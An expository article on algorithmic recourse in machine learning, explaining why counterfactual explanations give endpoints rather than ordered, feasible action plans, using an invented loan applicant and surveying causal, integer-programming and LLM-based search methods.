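# Algorithmic recourse as an ordered plan of feasible actions

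## Counterfactual explanations and the problem posed in 2020

Algorithmic recourse is a person's ability to change a machine-learning model's decision by changing things they control. Researchers also use the term for advice on how to do so. Recourse matters wherever a model helps decide who gets a loan, a job interview, an insurance policy or a public service, because the people it turns down usually want to know what would get them a different answer. One widely studied approach, dating from 2017, is the counterfactual explanation, which describes how a person's record would have had to differ for the model to decide otherwise. It leaves out how the person could make those changes, which would require separate actions that take time, depend on one another and can fail.

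### A refused loan

Dana is an invented loan applicant. The lender has four facts about her: an income of 40,000, savings of 5,000, no certificate, and 24 months in her current job. With the amounts in thousands, these facts form her feature vector, (40, 5, no, 24). Each entry is the value of one feature, and the lender's model uses no other information about her.

A classifier is a function that takes a feature vector and returns one label from a fixed set, here "approve" or "refuse". Developers normally train it. They feed in past cases whose outcomes they know and adjust the function's internal numbers, its weights, until its labels fit those outcomes well. A classifier that accepts or refuses applicants is a decision model, and Dana's lender has one simple enough to write on a single line. It approves an applicant if

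income + 2 × savings ≥ 60 and months in job ≥ 6.

Dana's score is 40 + 2 × 5 = 50, so the lender refuses her. Her 24 months in the job are more than enough, and the certificate is not part of the rule.

The decision boundary separates the feature vectors that get one label from those that get the other. For applicants with at least six months in their job, it is a straight line on a chart of income against savings, where income + 2 × savings = 60, and Dana is 10 points short of it. Most decision models have boundaries that no one could draw. Even the small neural network that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) used for a demonstration in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* has 941 weights.

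### The closest record with a different label

Wachter and colleagues wrote with European data protection law in mind, amid a dispute over whether it gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. They proposed that an explanation can be useful without describing how the model works internally. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to someone with an income of £30,000 and tells them it would have offered the loan if their income had been £45,000. Dana's lender could likewise tell her that it would have approved her with savings of 10, since 40 + 2 × 10 = 60.

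An income of 50 would also have done, and so would countless combinations of the two. To choose among them, Wachter and colleagues look for the smallest change that alters the result, which they call the "closest possible world". Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, a review of the field, write the problem compactly:

$$\arg\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') = y'$$

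Here $x$ is the applicant's actual feature vector, $f$ is the decision model, $y'$ is the label the applicant wants, and $d$ measures the distance between two feature vectors. The solution is the record $x'$ nearest to the applicant's current record among all those to which the model gives the desired label.

The 2017 method of Wachter and colleagues finds the answer indirectly, by multiplying the squared gap between the model's output and the target by a number λ, adding the distance $d$, and minimising the sum. They use the kind of optimiser that trains neural networks, but hold the model's weights fixed and vary the record. They then raise λ and solve again until the output is close enough to the target. For the distance, they suggest dividing each feature's change by a measure of how much that feature varies across the population, then adding up the results. This tends to produce records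 that differ from the original in only a few entries, which makes the differences easier to put into a sentence.

Wachter and colleagues demonstrated their formula on law-school data. Their network predicted first-year grades from race, earlier grades and entrance exam score, and they asked what would have to differ for a student to have an average prediction. For a student with an exam score of 39 and an above-average prediction, the answer was a score of 34. For a student with a score of 28 and a below-average prediction, the answer was a score of 33.5 and being white. Both answers correctly solve the minimisation problem, but they are useless as advice. The second is still good evidence that the model's predictions depend on race, a use of counterfactuals that Wachter and colleagues point out.

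### From explanation to recourse

Wachter and colleagues say an explanation can help someone understand a decision, contest it, or learn what to change for a better result next time. The altered record serves some of these aims well. If Dana really has savings of 10 and the lender's file is wrong, learning that savings of 10 would have been enough shows her which entry to dispute, and she doesn't need a plan for reaching that amount. A mistake in one entry also leaves the others unchanged, which is one reason Wachter and colleagues give for treating the features as if they were independent.

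Assuming that variables are independent is much worse when the aim is to help someone do better next time. Wachter and colleagues acknowledged that unforeseen links between variables, such as a rise in income that comes with a change of career, may undermine a counterfactual as a guide to future behaviour. They still thought detailed causal models were hard to build and unnecessary for their purpose.

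Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, made changing the outcome a subject of its own. They define recourse as a person's ability to change a model's decision by altering "actionable" inputs, such as income, but not age or marital status. They object that the 2017 method does not restrict its answers to changes a person can make, and the law-school result supports them. Their own method searches only among permitted changes. If it finds none, the person provably has no recourse under the model, at least within the limits the analyst has set. If it finds some, it can print them as a list, which they call a flipset. One entry in their hypothetical flipset is to go from five credit cards to three, and another is to have both a savings account and a retirement account. A refused applicant could act on these entries, but the flipset lists only current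 and required values, with no order or timetable.

Verma and colleagues remark that the difference between counterfactual explanations and recourse has blurred, because newer counterfactual generators also respect limits on what people can change. That is fair only if recourse means just a target within reach, and several researchers insist that it also includes the way to the target. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, complain that people learn from counterfactual explanations where they need to get to, but not how to get there. Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues (2020), in *A survey of algorithmic recourse*, distinguish two questions a refused applicant might ask, namely what profile would have led to the loan and what actions would have led the applicant to develop that profile. They catalogued more than 50 technical papers and found that the vast majority dealt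 with the first question.

*Towards Realistic Models of Change* (Beretta, 2026) gives the example of a student who fails an exam after getting five of ten multiple-choice questions right. The student would have passed with answer A to question 3 and answer B to question 6, but knowing this is almost useless for the resit a week later, which has new questions. Advice to study derivatives and integrals is more useful.

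### Research Challenge 2

The review by Verma and colleagues covers 39 papers that propose algorithms for generating counterfactual explanations, and it ends with 15 research challenges. Research Challenge 2 is to provide the explanations "as discrete and sequential steps of actions". They write that existing generators return only an endpoint, which is a modified feature vector that would receive the desired label. An endpoint by itself suggests that an applicant could change every feature at once and by any amount. Real actions are discrete and often sequential. Dana cannot earn a third of a certificate, and she may have to finish one thing before she can begin another. Verma and colleagues therefore want generators to produce a series of actions that takes the person from the current state to the modified one.

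The review's example needs the same correction. Alice, refused a mortgage, might be told to raise her income by 10,000 dollars, get a master's degree, or do some of both. Getting a degree is at least an action, but a higher income is a result, and the advice includes no way to achieve it. Alice would also be older by the time she finished the degree, and age is another of the four features in her record. Verma and colleagues note elsewhere in the review that a new degree has to come with a higher age, though they treat this as a causal link between features.

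Verma and colleagues present the challenge in one short paragraph, supported by their survey but no experiment. Their table comparing the methods has columns for features such as access to the model, the number of features changed and causal relations, but none for the order or duration of changes. They also report that none of the papers tested its output in a user study, so the field had no direct evidence on whether people could act on an endpoint. The paragraph was slightly too sweeping as a description of everything then in print, because the catalogue by Karimi and colleagues includes a method from October 2019, listed as "Action Sequences", that relies on program synthesis, the automatic construction of programs.

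Later work included *Consequence-aware Sequential Counterfactual Generation* (2021), which describes a shift from computing the counterfactual to finding an ordered sequence of actions that achieves it. Methods that return only the altered record persisted, and *Perfect Counterfactuals in Imperfect Worlds* (2024) repeated, in nearly the same terms, the 2020 criticism that they assume recourse happens instantly and in one step. The review came out in ACM Computing Surveys in December 2024, with three additional authors, as *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (Verma, Boonsanong and colleagues, 2024). The new title included recourse, which the 2020 version had covered in a short paragraph on terminology.

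### Four questions inside one challenge

A request for "a series of actions" raises four questions, and answering one does not answer the others.

Ustun and colleagues define an action as a list of amounts to add to the feature vector, so "savings +5" would count as an action for Dana. Beretta defines an action as a mapping from one state to another, which allows for side effects on features the person did not intend to change. Neither definition alone specifies the steps Dana should take to produce the change, such as putting money aside every month to increase her savings.

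The order of actions also matters. Verma and colleagues describe someone who follows advice to raise their income by moving to a better-paid job. The move shortens their time in their current job, which the model also takes into account, so they may end up worse placed than before. The rule Dana's lender uses has the same problem. A new job with an income of 50 would raise her score to 60 but set her months in the job to 0. The lender would refuse her again if she applied the next day, but would approve her if she waited six months and nothing else changed.

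Recourse also requires finding a plan, an ordered list of actions that leads from the present state to one with the desired label. The route affects which endpoint is worth choosing, so it should not be left until after the nearest endpoint has been computed. Beretta compares this to a mountaineer looking for shelter, for whom the refuge nearest in a straight line may not be the one that a topographic map shows is quickest to reach. Taking the route into account makes the search larger, because even five actions, each taken once, allow 120 orders.

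Finally, plans can go wrong. If Dana aims for savings of 10 but reaches only 9, her score is 58 and the lender refuses her, because the target lay exactly on the decision boundary. *Perfect Counterfactuals in Imperfect Worlds* addresses such deviations from the plan, which can easily invalidate recourse and which earlier work on sequences had largely ignored. The lender may also change its model. Verma and colleagues cite a figure of 12 to 18 months between model updates at some banks and card companies, but the papers they review assume a fixed model. They list model changes as a separate challenge. For applicants who cannot follow the original advice exactly, they propose an interactive service where a person could return at intervals, report their current state and get new instructions.

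## The modified datapoint, and why generators return it

Generators return an endpoint because they solve for a feature vector, $x'$. They choose $x'$ to minimise the distance $d(x, x')$, which depends only on the two records. Two plans that end at the same record are therefore assigned the same distance, even if one takes a week and the other takes three years.

Some researchers solve for the change itself. *CARLA* (Pawelczyk, Bielawski and colleagues, 2021), a paper on a software library for comparing recourse methods, writes the change as a vector $\delta$ and looks for the one that takes the least effort among those for which the model accepts $x + \delta$. Adding $\delta$ makes every change at once, and the sum is the same in any order, so $\delta$ doesn't show which change to make first, even though it looks more like advice than a modified datapoint does.

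### Dana's nearest counterfactual

Suppose Dana's lender uses the distance that Wachter and colleagues suggest, and that the typical variation among applicants is 20 for income and 5 for savings. The distance from Dana's record to another one is then

|change in income| / 20 + |change in savings| / 5.

Dana needs 10 more points. Raising her income from 40 to 50 costs 10/20 = 0.5, and raising her savings from 5 to 10 costs 5/5 = 1.0. Raising her income to 45 and her savings to 7.5 costs 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75. Each point costs 0.05 through income and 0.1 through savings, so raising only her income has the lowest cost. The generator returns (50, 5, no, 24), which the lender would pass on to Dana as "income 50".

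This result depends on the divisors. Without them, the distance would be 10 for the extra income and 5 for the extra savings, so the generator would return savings of 10 instead. Wachter and colleagues saw a larger effect in their law-school data. With a plain squared distance, their method gave one student an earlier grade average of −1.6 and another an average of 8.4. Grades span a much smaller range than exam scores, so even an absurd change in grades added little to the distance. When they divided by the typical variation, the method left the grades unchanged and changed the exam scores instead.

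But typical variation measures how much people differ from one another, and Dana needs to know how hard it is for one person to change. Unlike effort, distance is symmetric, so raising an income from 40 to 50 counts the same as lowering it from 50 to 40. Distance also obeys the triangle inequality, which effort need not do, so passing through a third record can never shorten the total. An intermediate step might well reduce Dana's total effort, since the certificate could qualify her for better-paid work. The lender's rule ignores the certificate, so in the generator's calculation getting one could only add to the distance.

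### What the usual additions repair

Researchers noticed early that the nearest record is often a poor recommendation, and they have added conditions to the problem. Verma and colleagues collect most of these in one objective. With the desired label written as a condition, it becomes

$$\min_{x' \in \mathcal{A}} \; \big[\, d(x, x') + g(x' - x) + l(x'; X) \,\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') = y'$$

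The distance and the condition are the same as in the basic problem. The set $\mathcal{A}$ contains the permitted records, $g$ is a penalty that grows with the number of changed features, and $l$ is a penalty for straying from the training data $X$.

Restricting the search to $\mathcal{A}$ rules out records that would require Dana to be younger or to come from another country. Ustun and colleagues give each feature its own list of permitted changes, which can depend on its current value. For example, a doctorate can go from "no" to "yes" but never back. Verma and colleagues report a distinction between features that can change and features that a person can change directly. A credit score can change, but a person can't change it directly because it depends on things like income and debt. Ustun and colleagues class income as actionable, but Dana, like most employees, cannot set her own pay.

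The penalty $g$ favours short recommendations, which people find easier to understand, and one method in the review allows at most two changed features. But the number of changed entries doesn't reliably indicate how many things a person has to do. "Income 50" changes one entry but might require a course, a dozen applications and several interviews. Moving to another city for work is one decision that could change half the record.

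Staying close to the training data helps a method avoid producing records unlike anyone's. In the documentation for its Alibi library, the software company Seldon warns that counterfactuals with few changes are often hard to interpret if the method ignores how the training data are distributed. The penalty $l$ helps with this, but the existence of people with similar records is no evidence that this applicant could acquire such a record. Pawelczyk and colleagues compared 11 methods and counted how many constraints, such as a fixed age or sex, each one broke. On census data, with a neural network as the decision model, the methods that stay close to the data broke an average of 1.28 to 1.82 constraints per recommendation, while those that treat features as independent broke 0.09 to 0.83. Part of the gap arises because several of the methods that stay close to the data cannot hold a feature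 fixed.

The objective has no term for causal links between features, which Verma and colleagues describe only in words. Pawelczyk and colleagues point out that ignoring these links makes recommendations look easier to follow than they are. A causal model, if someone can supply one, can predict how changing one feature affects the others, but it doesn't specify what the applicant should do or when.

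### What the endpoint form makes possible

A narrow problem is easier to set up, because nobody has to catalogue applicants' possible actions, with the cost and duration of each, before the generator can run. Anyone with access to the model can also check the answer. In *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) point out that the causes of a computer system's decision are easier to establish than causes in nature, because one can change the input and observe the output. Dana's lender can confirm "income 50" by running the altered record through its rule, without knowing anything about the job market. Fernández-Loría and colleagues add that such a test does not necessarily reveal anything about causes outside the system.

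For the same reason, endpoint methods work on black boxes, models whose inner workings the generator cannot inspect. Seldon's *CF*, the page on Alibi's basic counterfactual method, says the software needs only a function that takes a record and returns probabilities. The software changes each feature slightly, calls the function again, and uses the differences in the output to determine which way to move.

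For linear models, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold, the endpoint form allows exact answers. Ustun and colleagues write the search as an integer program, an optimisation problem in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. They first reduce the possible changes in each feature $j$ to a finite list $a_{j1}, a_{j2}, \dots$ and calculate the cost $c_{jk}$ of each entry in advance. A switch $v_{jk}$ is 1 if the solution uses that entry and 0 if it does not. In slightly simplified notation, the program is

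$$\min \sum_{j,k} c_{jk} v_{jk} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{j,k} w_j a_{jk} v_{jk} \ge -\sum_j w_j x_j, \qquad \sum_k v_{jk} \le 1 \text{ for each } j$$

where the $w_j$ are the model's weights, including a constant term. The first condition makes the changes large enough to flip the decision, and the second allows at most one change per feature.

Dana already passes the test on months in the job, so only her score has to change, and the first condition becomes change in income + 2 × change in savings ≥ 10. If income can rise by 0, 5, 10 or 15 and savings by 0, 2.5 or 5, there are 12 combinations. Nine satisfy the condition, and the lowest-cost one raises income by 10 and leaves savings unchanged, at a cost of 0.5. Real problems have far too many combinations to list, but solvers can discard large groups of them at once. In experiments by Ustun and colleagues, a commercial solver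 took less than a tenth of a second to return either the lowest-cost change or a proof that no permitted change would work.

That speed lets an auditor examine everyone a model refuses. Ustun and colleagues did this with data on 30,000 credit-card customers, without producing a plan for any of them. They trained a series of models with an increasingly strong penalty on the weights, which leaves fewer features in use. Accuracy hardly changed, but the median cost of recourse rose from 0.20 to 0.39, where 0.39 means the person must move at least one feature by 39 percentiles. Some customers lost recourse altogether because of a feature recording whether they had ever defaulted on a loan, which nobody can undo. The lender could record recent defaults instead.

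The guarantee does not hold for more complex models. Ustun and colleagues suggest approximating such a model with a linear one near the applicant's record, but note that this loses the proof of impossibility. Pawelczyk and colleagues tried the approximation on neural networks, and it succeeded in 28 per cent of cases on the census data and 7 per cent on a credit dataset.

### The argument against endpoints

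The case against using endpoints as advice rests on three premises:

1. Advice must name something a person can do.
2. An endpoint consists of feature values.
3. Several sequences of actions, with different costs, may lead to the same endpoint, or none may.

If they hold, an endpoint is not yet advice, and its distance from the applicant's record is not the cost of getting there.

Requiring all advice to name an action is too strict. "Save another 5,000" describes a result, but Dana presumably knows how to save and knows her own budget better than the lender does. A target is enough for someone who already has the means to reach it, though a generator can't determine how many applicants do. The requirement is much more reasonable for a target like a higher income, where most of the difficulty is in finding a way to reach it.

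By definition, an endpoint consists of feature values, but some values are close to actions. One entry in a flipset from the credit-card audit changes the customer's most recent payment from $0 to $790, which the customer can do by paying $790. Another raises the number of months with a zero balance, out of the last six, from one to four. This takes at least three months, though the flipset lists it in the same format as the payment. Other entries make no sense as advice. For a 28-year-old in a second credit dataset, Ustun and colleagues print a flipset that includes lowering the number of payments 30 to 59 days late from one to zero and raising the number 60 to 89 days late from zero to one. The customer cannot undo a late payment, and would have to pay a bill about two months late to add one.

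The features missing from the list also matter. Wachter and colleagues define a counterfactual explanation with all other variables held constant. Ustun and colleagues therefore warn that people who make every change in a flipset may still fail if they unknowingly alter a feature it leaves out. Dana's move to a better-paid job would be an example.

Dana's case also supports the premise about sequences. She could reach an income of 50 through a pay rise, through extra shifts, or through a new job followed by a six-month wait, and the generator assigns each the same cost of 0.5. If her employer has frozen pay and nobody will hire her at 50, no sequence gets her to that income, whereas she could reach savings of 10 in ten months if she could put aside 500 a month. The generator would still rank income first. A pay rise that took a month to arrange would also not lead to exactly (50, 5, no, 24),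 because she would have been in the job for 25 months by then. Her lender's rule never penalises extra months, so this doesn't matter here, but a model that penalises age could refuse someone who had made every change on the list.

A defender of endpoints can answer that feature constraints already exclude whatever an applicant cannot reach. *Prediction without Preclusion* (2023) develops this idea furthest. Its method builds a reachable set, which contains the feature vectors a person could have without breaking any constraint, and checks whether the model gives any of them the desired label. If the set is complete and none of its vectors gets that label, the person has no recourse. If the set is incomplete and none has been found, the method abstains and flags the case. The set does not depend on the decision model, so an auditor can build it once and reuse it for other models.

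This excludes endpoints that no sequence can reach, provided the constraints are right. To rule out "income 50" for Dana, someone would have to know about the pay freeze and add it as a constraint, because a general constraint such as "income can rise" allows that value. Ustun and colleagues recommend loose bounds on features like income, to avoid wrongly declaring that a person has no recourse. That is sensible for an audit, where the cost function will assign a drastic change a large value, but advice needs tight bounds. Setting tight bounds for each applicant also requires some of the work that the endpoint form was supposed to save. In addition, a reachable set records only whether a vector belongs to it. Dana's pay rise and her extra shifts lead to the same vector, so the set cannot show that one of them would be easier.

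The argument is therefore a stronger objection to minimising distance than to returning only an endpoint. A lender could always add a route to a well-chosen endpoint afterwards, but minimising distance gives little reason to expect that the endpoint will be well chosen.

### What current software returns

Widely used libraries still return altered records. DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations), an open-source Python library, prints a table with one row per counterfactual and a dash wherever a feature keeps its value. In its introductory example, a model predicts a low income for a married 29-year-old woman in a blue-collar job. The first row changes her employer to the government and her marital status to single, and the second combines the government job with an associate degree. The table does not show whether she should get the degree before the job.

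Users of DiCE can choose which features may vary and within what range. The developers explain in the documentation that this is not enough, since 20 is a possible age but a 22-year-old cannot become 20, and they leave such constraints to "a future release". Another example on the same page, with output from July 2025, changes a person's age from 50 to 17. That example was run to find changes that would turn a high-income prediction into a low-income one, so it isn't meant as advice, but the default settings don't prevent the same change in a recommendation.

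Alibi returns the altered record with its distance from the original, its predicted class and the class probabilities. The result's "index" field gives the step of the search at which the software found the record, not a step in a plan. CARLA, the library by Pawelczyk and colleagues, has a stricter format. According to its *Examples*, a new method should return a table with one altered record for each applicant, or a missing value if there is none. A method that computed a plan would have to discard it to be included in the comparison.

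A possible exception is a Julia library from JuliaTrustworthyAI, which has a function that returns "the entire counterfactual path". This path is a series of records, so it shows intermediate states but not the actions that would take a person from one to the next.

### A tree of edits that still yields endpoints

Language models can propose changes without being trained for the task, so they might be able to supply the missing steps. *Agentic Search for Counterfactual Recourse Under Fixed LLM Budgets* (Tabei, 2026) uses one to search through successive edits to an applicant's record. Its method, ReCo-MCTS, is a version of Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of possibilities and mostly explores the branches that have done well so far.

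Each node of the tree is a candidate record, with the applicant's own record at the root. To decide where to continue, the program moves down the tree, at each level choosing the child $n$ with the highest value of

$$\frac{W(n)}{N(n)} + \sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{\frac{\log N(\text{parent})}{N(n)}}$$

where $W(n)$ is the total reward collected through that node and $N(n)$ is the number of visits to it. The first part favours nodes with a high average reward, and the second favours nodes that the search has rarely tried. The language model then proposes five sets of edits to the chosen record, each changing up to three features. The program applies each set to its own copy of the record, discards any that break the constraints, and runs the rest through the decision model. All the admissible records become new nodes, including those that the decision model refuses. Their reward depends mainly on the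 probability of acceptance, with smaller contributions for closeness to the original record, for few changed features and for novelty. After 30 calls to the language model, the program returns every distinct record that the decision model accepted.

Tabei tested this on four datasets with 100 refused records from each. ReCo-MCTS found an average of 75.20 distinct counterfactuals per person, against 21.04 for DiCE. ReCo-MCTS found at least one for 395 of the 400 people, and DiCE did so for 398. The counterfactuals from ReCo-MCTS changed more features, 4.22 on average, while the averages for DiCE ranged from 1.77 to 2.30 across the datasets. ReCo-MCTS also took longer, at 232 seconds per person against about one second for DiCE. Limiting the language model to one edit per proposal reduced the average number of changed features to 2.76, but also reduced the average number of counterfactuals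 to 52.50.

The tree does contain sequences, since a chain of edits leads from the applicant's original record to each accepted record. ReCo-MCTS leaves these chains out of its output, and they would make poor plans anyway. It measures closeness directly between the original record and the candidate, so it doesn't penalize longer chains. A chain can continue past a record that the decision model has accepted, although a real applicant would stop there and take the loan. One edit can also undo an earlier one, because the rules require only that each edit change a value in the record before it. Putting an edit such as "income 50" in a sequence also makes it no easier to carry out.

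## What makes a change a feasible action

Dana can only follow a plan made up of things she can do, so a generator of plans needs a definition of an action. Ramakrishnan, Lee and Albarghouthi (2019), in *Synthesizing Action Sequences for Modifying Model Decisions*, treat an action as a function that takes the applicant's current state and a parameter and returns a new state:

$$a : X \times R \to X$$

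Here $X$ is the set of possible feature vectors and $R$ is the set of parameters. For example, the action "increase savings" with the parameter 1,000 returns the same record with 1,000 more in savings.

Each action also has a precondition and a cost, and both depend on the state and the parameter. The precondition is a true-or-false test of whether the applicant can take the action. Renting a car might require the applicant to be at least 21, and raising a credit score by $r$ points requires that the new score be no higher than 850, the top of the scale. The cost varies with the state because the same action can be harder for one person than for another. In an example from Ramakrishnan and colleagues, getting a credit card in the United States is much easier for someone with a credit history than for someone who has just arrived on a work visa.

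Their definition of an action doesn't include a duration. Actions for loan applicants need one, because an applicant's age and time in a job keep increasing while they do other things. Ramakrishnan and colleagues handle this case by case, with an action called "Wait Years" and an "Add Education" action that raises the person's age as well as their education. It is simpler to give every action a duration and use it to update the features that depend on time.

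A feature edit only adds an amount to an entry in the record, and its conditions concern only the values of the features. *Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions* (2026) still defines feasibility this way, using fixed features, permitted directions of change and causal constraints.

### Dana's three actions

Suppose that Dana's employer has frozen pay and offers no extra shifts, and that every better-paid job within her reach requires the certificate. She then has three actions, with amounts in thousands:

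| Action | Precondition | Duration | Effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | savings ≥ 3 | 6 months | savings −3, certificate becomes "yes", months in job +6 |
| Change job | certificate is "yes" | 1 month | income becomes 54, months in job become 0 |
| Save | none | 6 months | savings +1 if income is below 50, otherwise +3; months in job +6 |

Save takes her from her current state, (40, 5, no, 24), to (40, 6, no, 30) and raises her score from 50 to 52. Study takes her to (40, 2, yes, 30) instead and lowers her score to 44, because the course uses up savings that the lender counts. She cannot change jobs yet.

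A fixed list of additions to the record could not represent these actions, because their effects depend on her situation when she takes them. "Change job" reduces her time in the job by 24 months if she does it today, but by 30 if she studies first. "Save" adds 1 or 3, depending on her income.

The generator's advice to Dana was "income 50", or in full (50, 5, no, 24). Only Change job affects her income, and it always sets it to 54. Her income is 40 until she changes job and 54 afterwards, so no sequence of these actions brings it to 50. The endpoint also combines a higher income with no certificate, which is impossible because the better job requires one. Reading the advice as "at least 50" doesn't make it work either, because Dana would have to study and then change job, which would leave her at (54, 2, yes, 0), with a score of 58 and no time in her new job.

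She can reach savings of 10, a change whose distance was twice that of "income 50". Doing so takes five rounds of Save, or 30 months, and leaves her at (40, 10, no, 54) with a score of exactly 60.

All of this depends on the catalogue, the list of actions the generator can use. If Dana's cousin would hire her at 50 without a certificate, the catalogue is missing an action, and the proof of impossibility doesn't show that she has no feasible plan.

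### Features that change and features a person can change

Karimi and colleagues sort features into actionable ones, such as a bank balance; immutable ones, such as race; and mutable but non-actionable ones, such as a credit score, which changes only through other features.

The last two types differ only because features can affect one another. Otherwise, acting on a feature would be the only way to change it. A recommendation may not include acting directly on a credit score, but it may include acting on salary or savings, which changes the score in turn. For an immutable feature, Karimi and colleagues also rule out acting on any of its causes, so treating race as immutable means treating birthplace as immutable too.

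A feature's type can depend on the person. A plumber who sets her own prices can change her income more or less directly, but Dana's income and her months in the job are mutable and non-actionable.

Karimi and colleagues also let the feasibility of a change depend on other features, both before and after the action. For example, someone on a temporary visa cannot apply for credit, and a patient may have heart surgery only after medication has brought their blood pressure under control. These conditions function as preconditions. The three types are useful when there is no complete catalogue of actions, but such a catalogue makes them unnecessary because it already specifies which features can change and how.

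### Actions as interventions in a causal model

Even with the right types, an endpoint can be a bad guide to action. Karimi and colleagues explain why with a structural causal model, a set of equations that determine each feature's value from the features that cause it and from background factors outside the record.

In their example, an applicant has a salary $X_1$ of \$75,000 and a bank balance $X_2$ of \$25,000. The lender approves applicants for whom $X_1 + 5X_2$ reaches 225,000, and this one has 200,000. The nearest counterfactuals are a salary of \$100,000 or a balance of \$30,000. But people in this example save 30 per cent of their salary, so the balance obeys the equation

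$$X_2 := 0.3\,X_1 + U_2$$

where $U_2$ stands for everything else that affects it.

An intervention, written $\text{do}(X_1 := 85{,}000)$, replaces the equation for salary with a fixed value and leaves the equation for the balance in place. Working out its effect takes three steps:

1. Find the background factor from the applicant's actual record: $U_2 = 25{,}000 - 0.3 \times 75{,}000 = 2{,}500$.
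2. Set the salary to 85,000.
3. Recalculate the balance: $0.3 \times 85{,}000 + 2{,}500 = 28{,}000$.

The new total is 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000, which is just enough. A \$10,000 raise achieves the same result as the counterfactual's \$25,000 raise, because each extra dollar of salary adds 1 to the total directly and another 1.5 by increasing the balance.

Karimi and colleagues measure cost by dividing each deliberate change by the range of the feature. By that measure, putting an extra \$5,000 in the bank costs about twice as much as the pay rise. But the pay rise leads to a record further from the original, because it changes both the salary and the bank balance. A generator that minimises distance would therefore pick the deposit, despite its higher cost.

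The links between features can also work against the applicant. Suppose the better-paid jobs are all in an expensive city, so each extra dollar of salary reduces the balance by 30 cents. An applicant who follows the counterfactual and raises their salary to \$100,000 ends up with a balance of \$17,500 and a total of 187,500, which is lower than when they started. Karimi and colleagues give the similar example of a rice farm that moves to higher ground to follow a counterfactual. The temperature drops by about a degree for every 100 metres of altitude, so the predicted yield may not improve.

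"Algorithmic Recourse: from Counterfactual Explanations to Interventions" proves that changing only the features that differ in the counterfactual record leads to that record, in general, only if those features have no effects on others. The paper proposes searching instead for the set of interventions that gets the desired label with the least effort, after accounting for their effects on other features. If the causal model is correct, these interventions never take more effort than acting to reach the counterfactual record, because the search includes that option.

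In a test on German credit data, a 32-year-old man wanted to borrow \$1,938 over 24 months. The endpoint method recommended being six years older. The causal method recommended waiting one year and asking for \$800 less, which took 42 per cent less effort by the test's measure. Across 50 refused applicants, the endpoint recommendations took on average 39 per cent more effort than the causal ones with one decision model and 65 per cent more with another. Karimi and colleagues estimated the causal equations behind these figures by linear regression, so the figures show how much effort the method saves if those equations are right. They acknowledge that the true causal model is rarely known in practice, but reply that endpoint methods also make unstated causal assumptions, either that features are independent or that holding them fixed takes no effort.

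An intervention can replace the normal causes of a feature or add to them. If someone borrows from family to increase their balance, the loan should add to the 30 per cent they already save, because they would be unwise to stop saving. A greenhouse, by contrast, cancels the effect of altitude on temperature. Whoever sets up the problem has to choose between these forms, because the equations do not determine which interventions are possible.

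An intervention does not have to specify who carries it out, so "set salary to 85,000" counts as one even for an employee like Dana. Karimi and colleagues also leave actions that intervene on several features together, such as taking a new job, for later work. The example also leaves out time, so the balance rises by \$3,000 as soon as the salary does, although nobody can save part of a salary before earning it.

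### A credit score, a loan term and an interest rate

An action can meet the formal definition without being something a person can do. Ramakrishnan and colleagues tried their method on data from the American mortgage company Fannie Mae, with a neural network as the decision model. Their example output is a sequence of three actions: increase the credit score by 17 points, reduce the loan term by 43 months, and increase the interest rate by 0.621.

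The first step in the sequence, raising the credit score by 17 points, is a result of some action the borrower takes. Paying off a credit card might achieve it, but the sequence doesn't mention the card, and nobody can be sure in advance how many points paying it off would add.

Shortening the loan is closer to an action, since a borrower can ask for a different term. But the lender has to agree, and lenders tend to offer a few standard terms, so a reduction of 43 months may not be available. A shorter loan also means higher monthly payments, which would raise the borrower's debt-to-income ratio, another feature in the data.

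The lender sets the interest rate. A borrower can accept a higher one, perhaps in return for lower fees, but offering to pay more interest would be an odd way to try to look like a safer customer. The recommendation probably reflects a pattern in the network more than what helps someone get a mortgage.

The borrower could begin only one of these three actions, and that one is a request. Yet all three fit the definition. "Change Interest Rate" takes a state and a parameter and returns a new state, and its only precondition is that the new rate be between 0 and 30. The other four mortgage actions also have only range limits. Ramakrishnan and colleagues judge their results reasonable because none of them changes a feature by a negligible amount, but this tests the size of a change, not whether the borrower can make it.

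The fault is in the mortgage catalogue itself, not in its format, because the catalogue for German credit data uses the same format and is much better. Its actions include finding a guarantor, for applicants who have none, and becoming a citizen, for those who are not citizens. It is clear what these actions mean and who has to do them.

So the definition must also require that the applicant is the one who acts. Applied strictly, this condition would exclude too much, because a guarantor has to be willing and Dana cannot change jobs unless an employer hires her. It seems enough to require that an action start with something the applicant does, and to treat the other party's agreement as a precondition or their possible refusal as a chance that the action fails.

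### How large an action should be

Half the savings are worth half as much to Dana's lender, but a partly finished certificate is worth nothing. The parameter in the definition allows for both cases. In Ramakrishnan and colleagues' method, a continuous action has a numeric parameter to choose, such as an amount of money, and a categorical action, such as finding a guarantor, has none. They class "Add Education" as continuous, however, so their method could in principle recommend a fraction of an educational level.

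A categorical action can still involve many steps. "Get a degree" includes applying, finding money for the fees, passing several years of exams and perhaps working fewer hours in the meantime. Listing it as one step keeps the plan short but omits most of what could go wrong. Dana's Study action has the same problem on a smaller scale. If she pays for the course and drops out after three months, her record is (40, 2, no, 27). Her score is 44 and she has no certificate, so she is worse off than if she had done nothing. The catalogue doesn't include this state because Study always runs to the end.

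Splitting every action into its smallest parts would be no better, because each extra action makes the search for a plan harder. Dana doesn't need a separate entry for filling in the enrolment form. It makes sense to divide an action where the applicant might stop, where someone else makes a decision, or where a feature in the decision model changes. By that standard, Study should be at least two actions, enrolling and passing, since Dana spends the money at the start and gets the certificate at the end.

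### Where the catalogue comes from

Most catalogues come from whoever builds the system. Ramakrishnan and colleagues suggest that a domain expert could write the list, but they wrote the 18 actions for their three financial datasets themselves. Kim, Park and Cho (2026) also wrote their own list in *CARRE*, with six actions for a telephone company that wants to keep its customers. These include a price discount, a switch to a 24-month contract and a switch to automatic payment. Each action has eligibility conditions, a rule for changing the customer's record, and a cost between 1.0 and 3.5.

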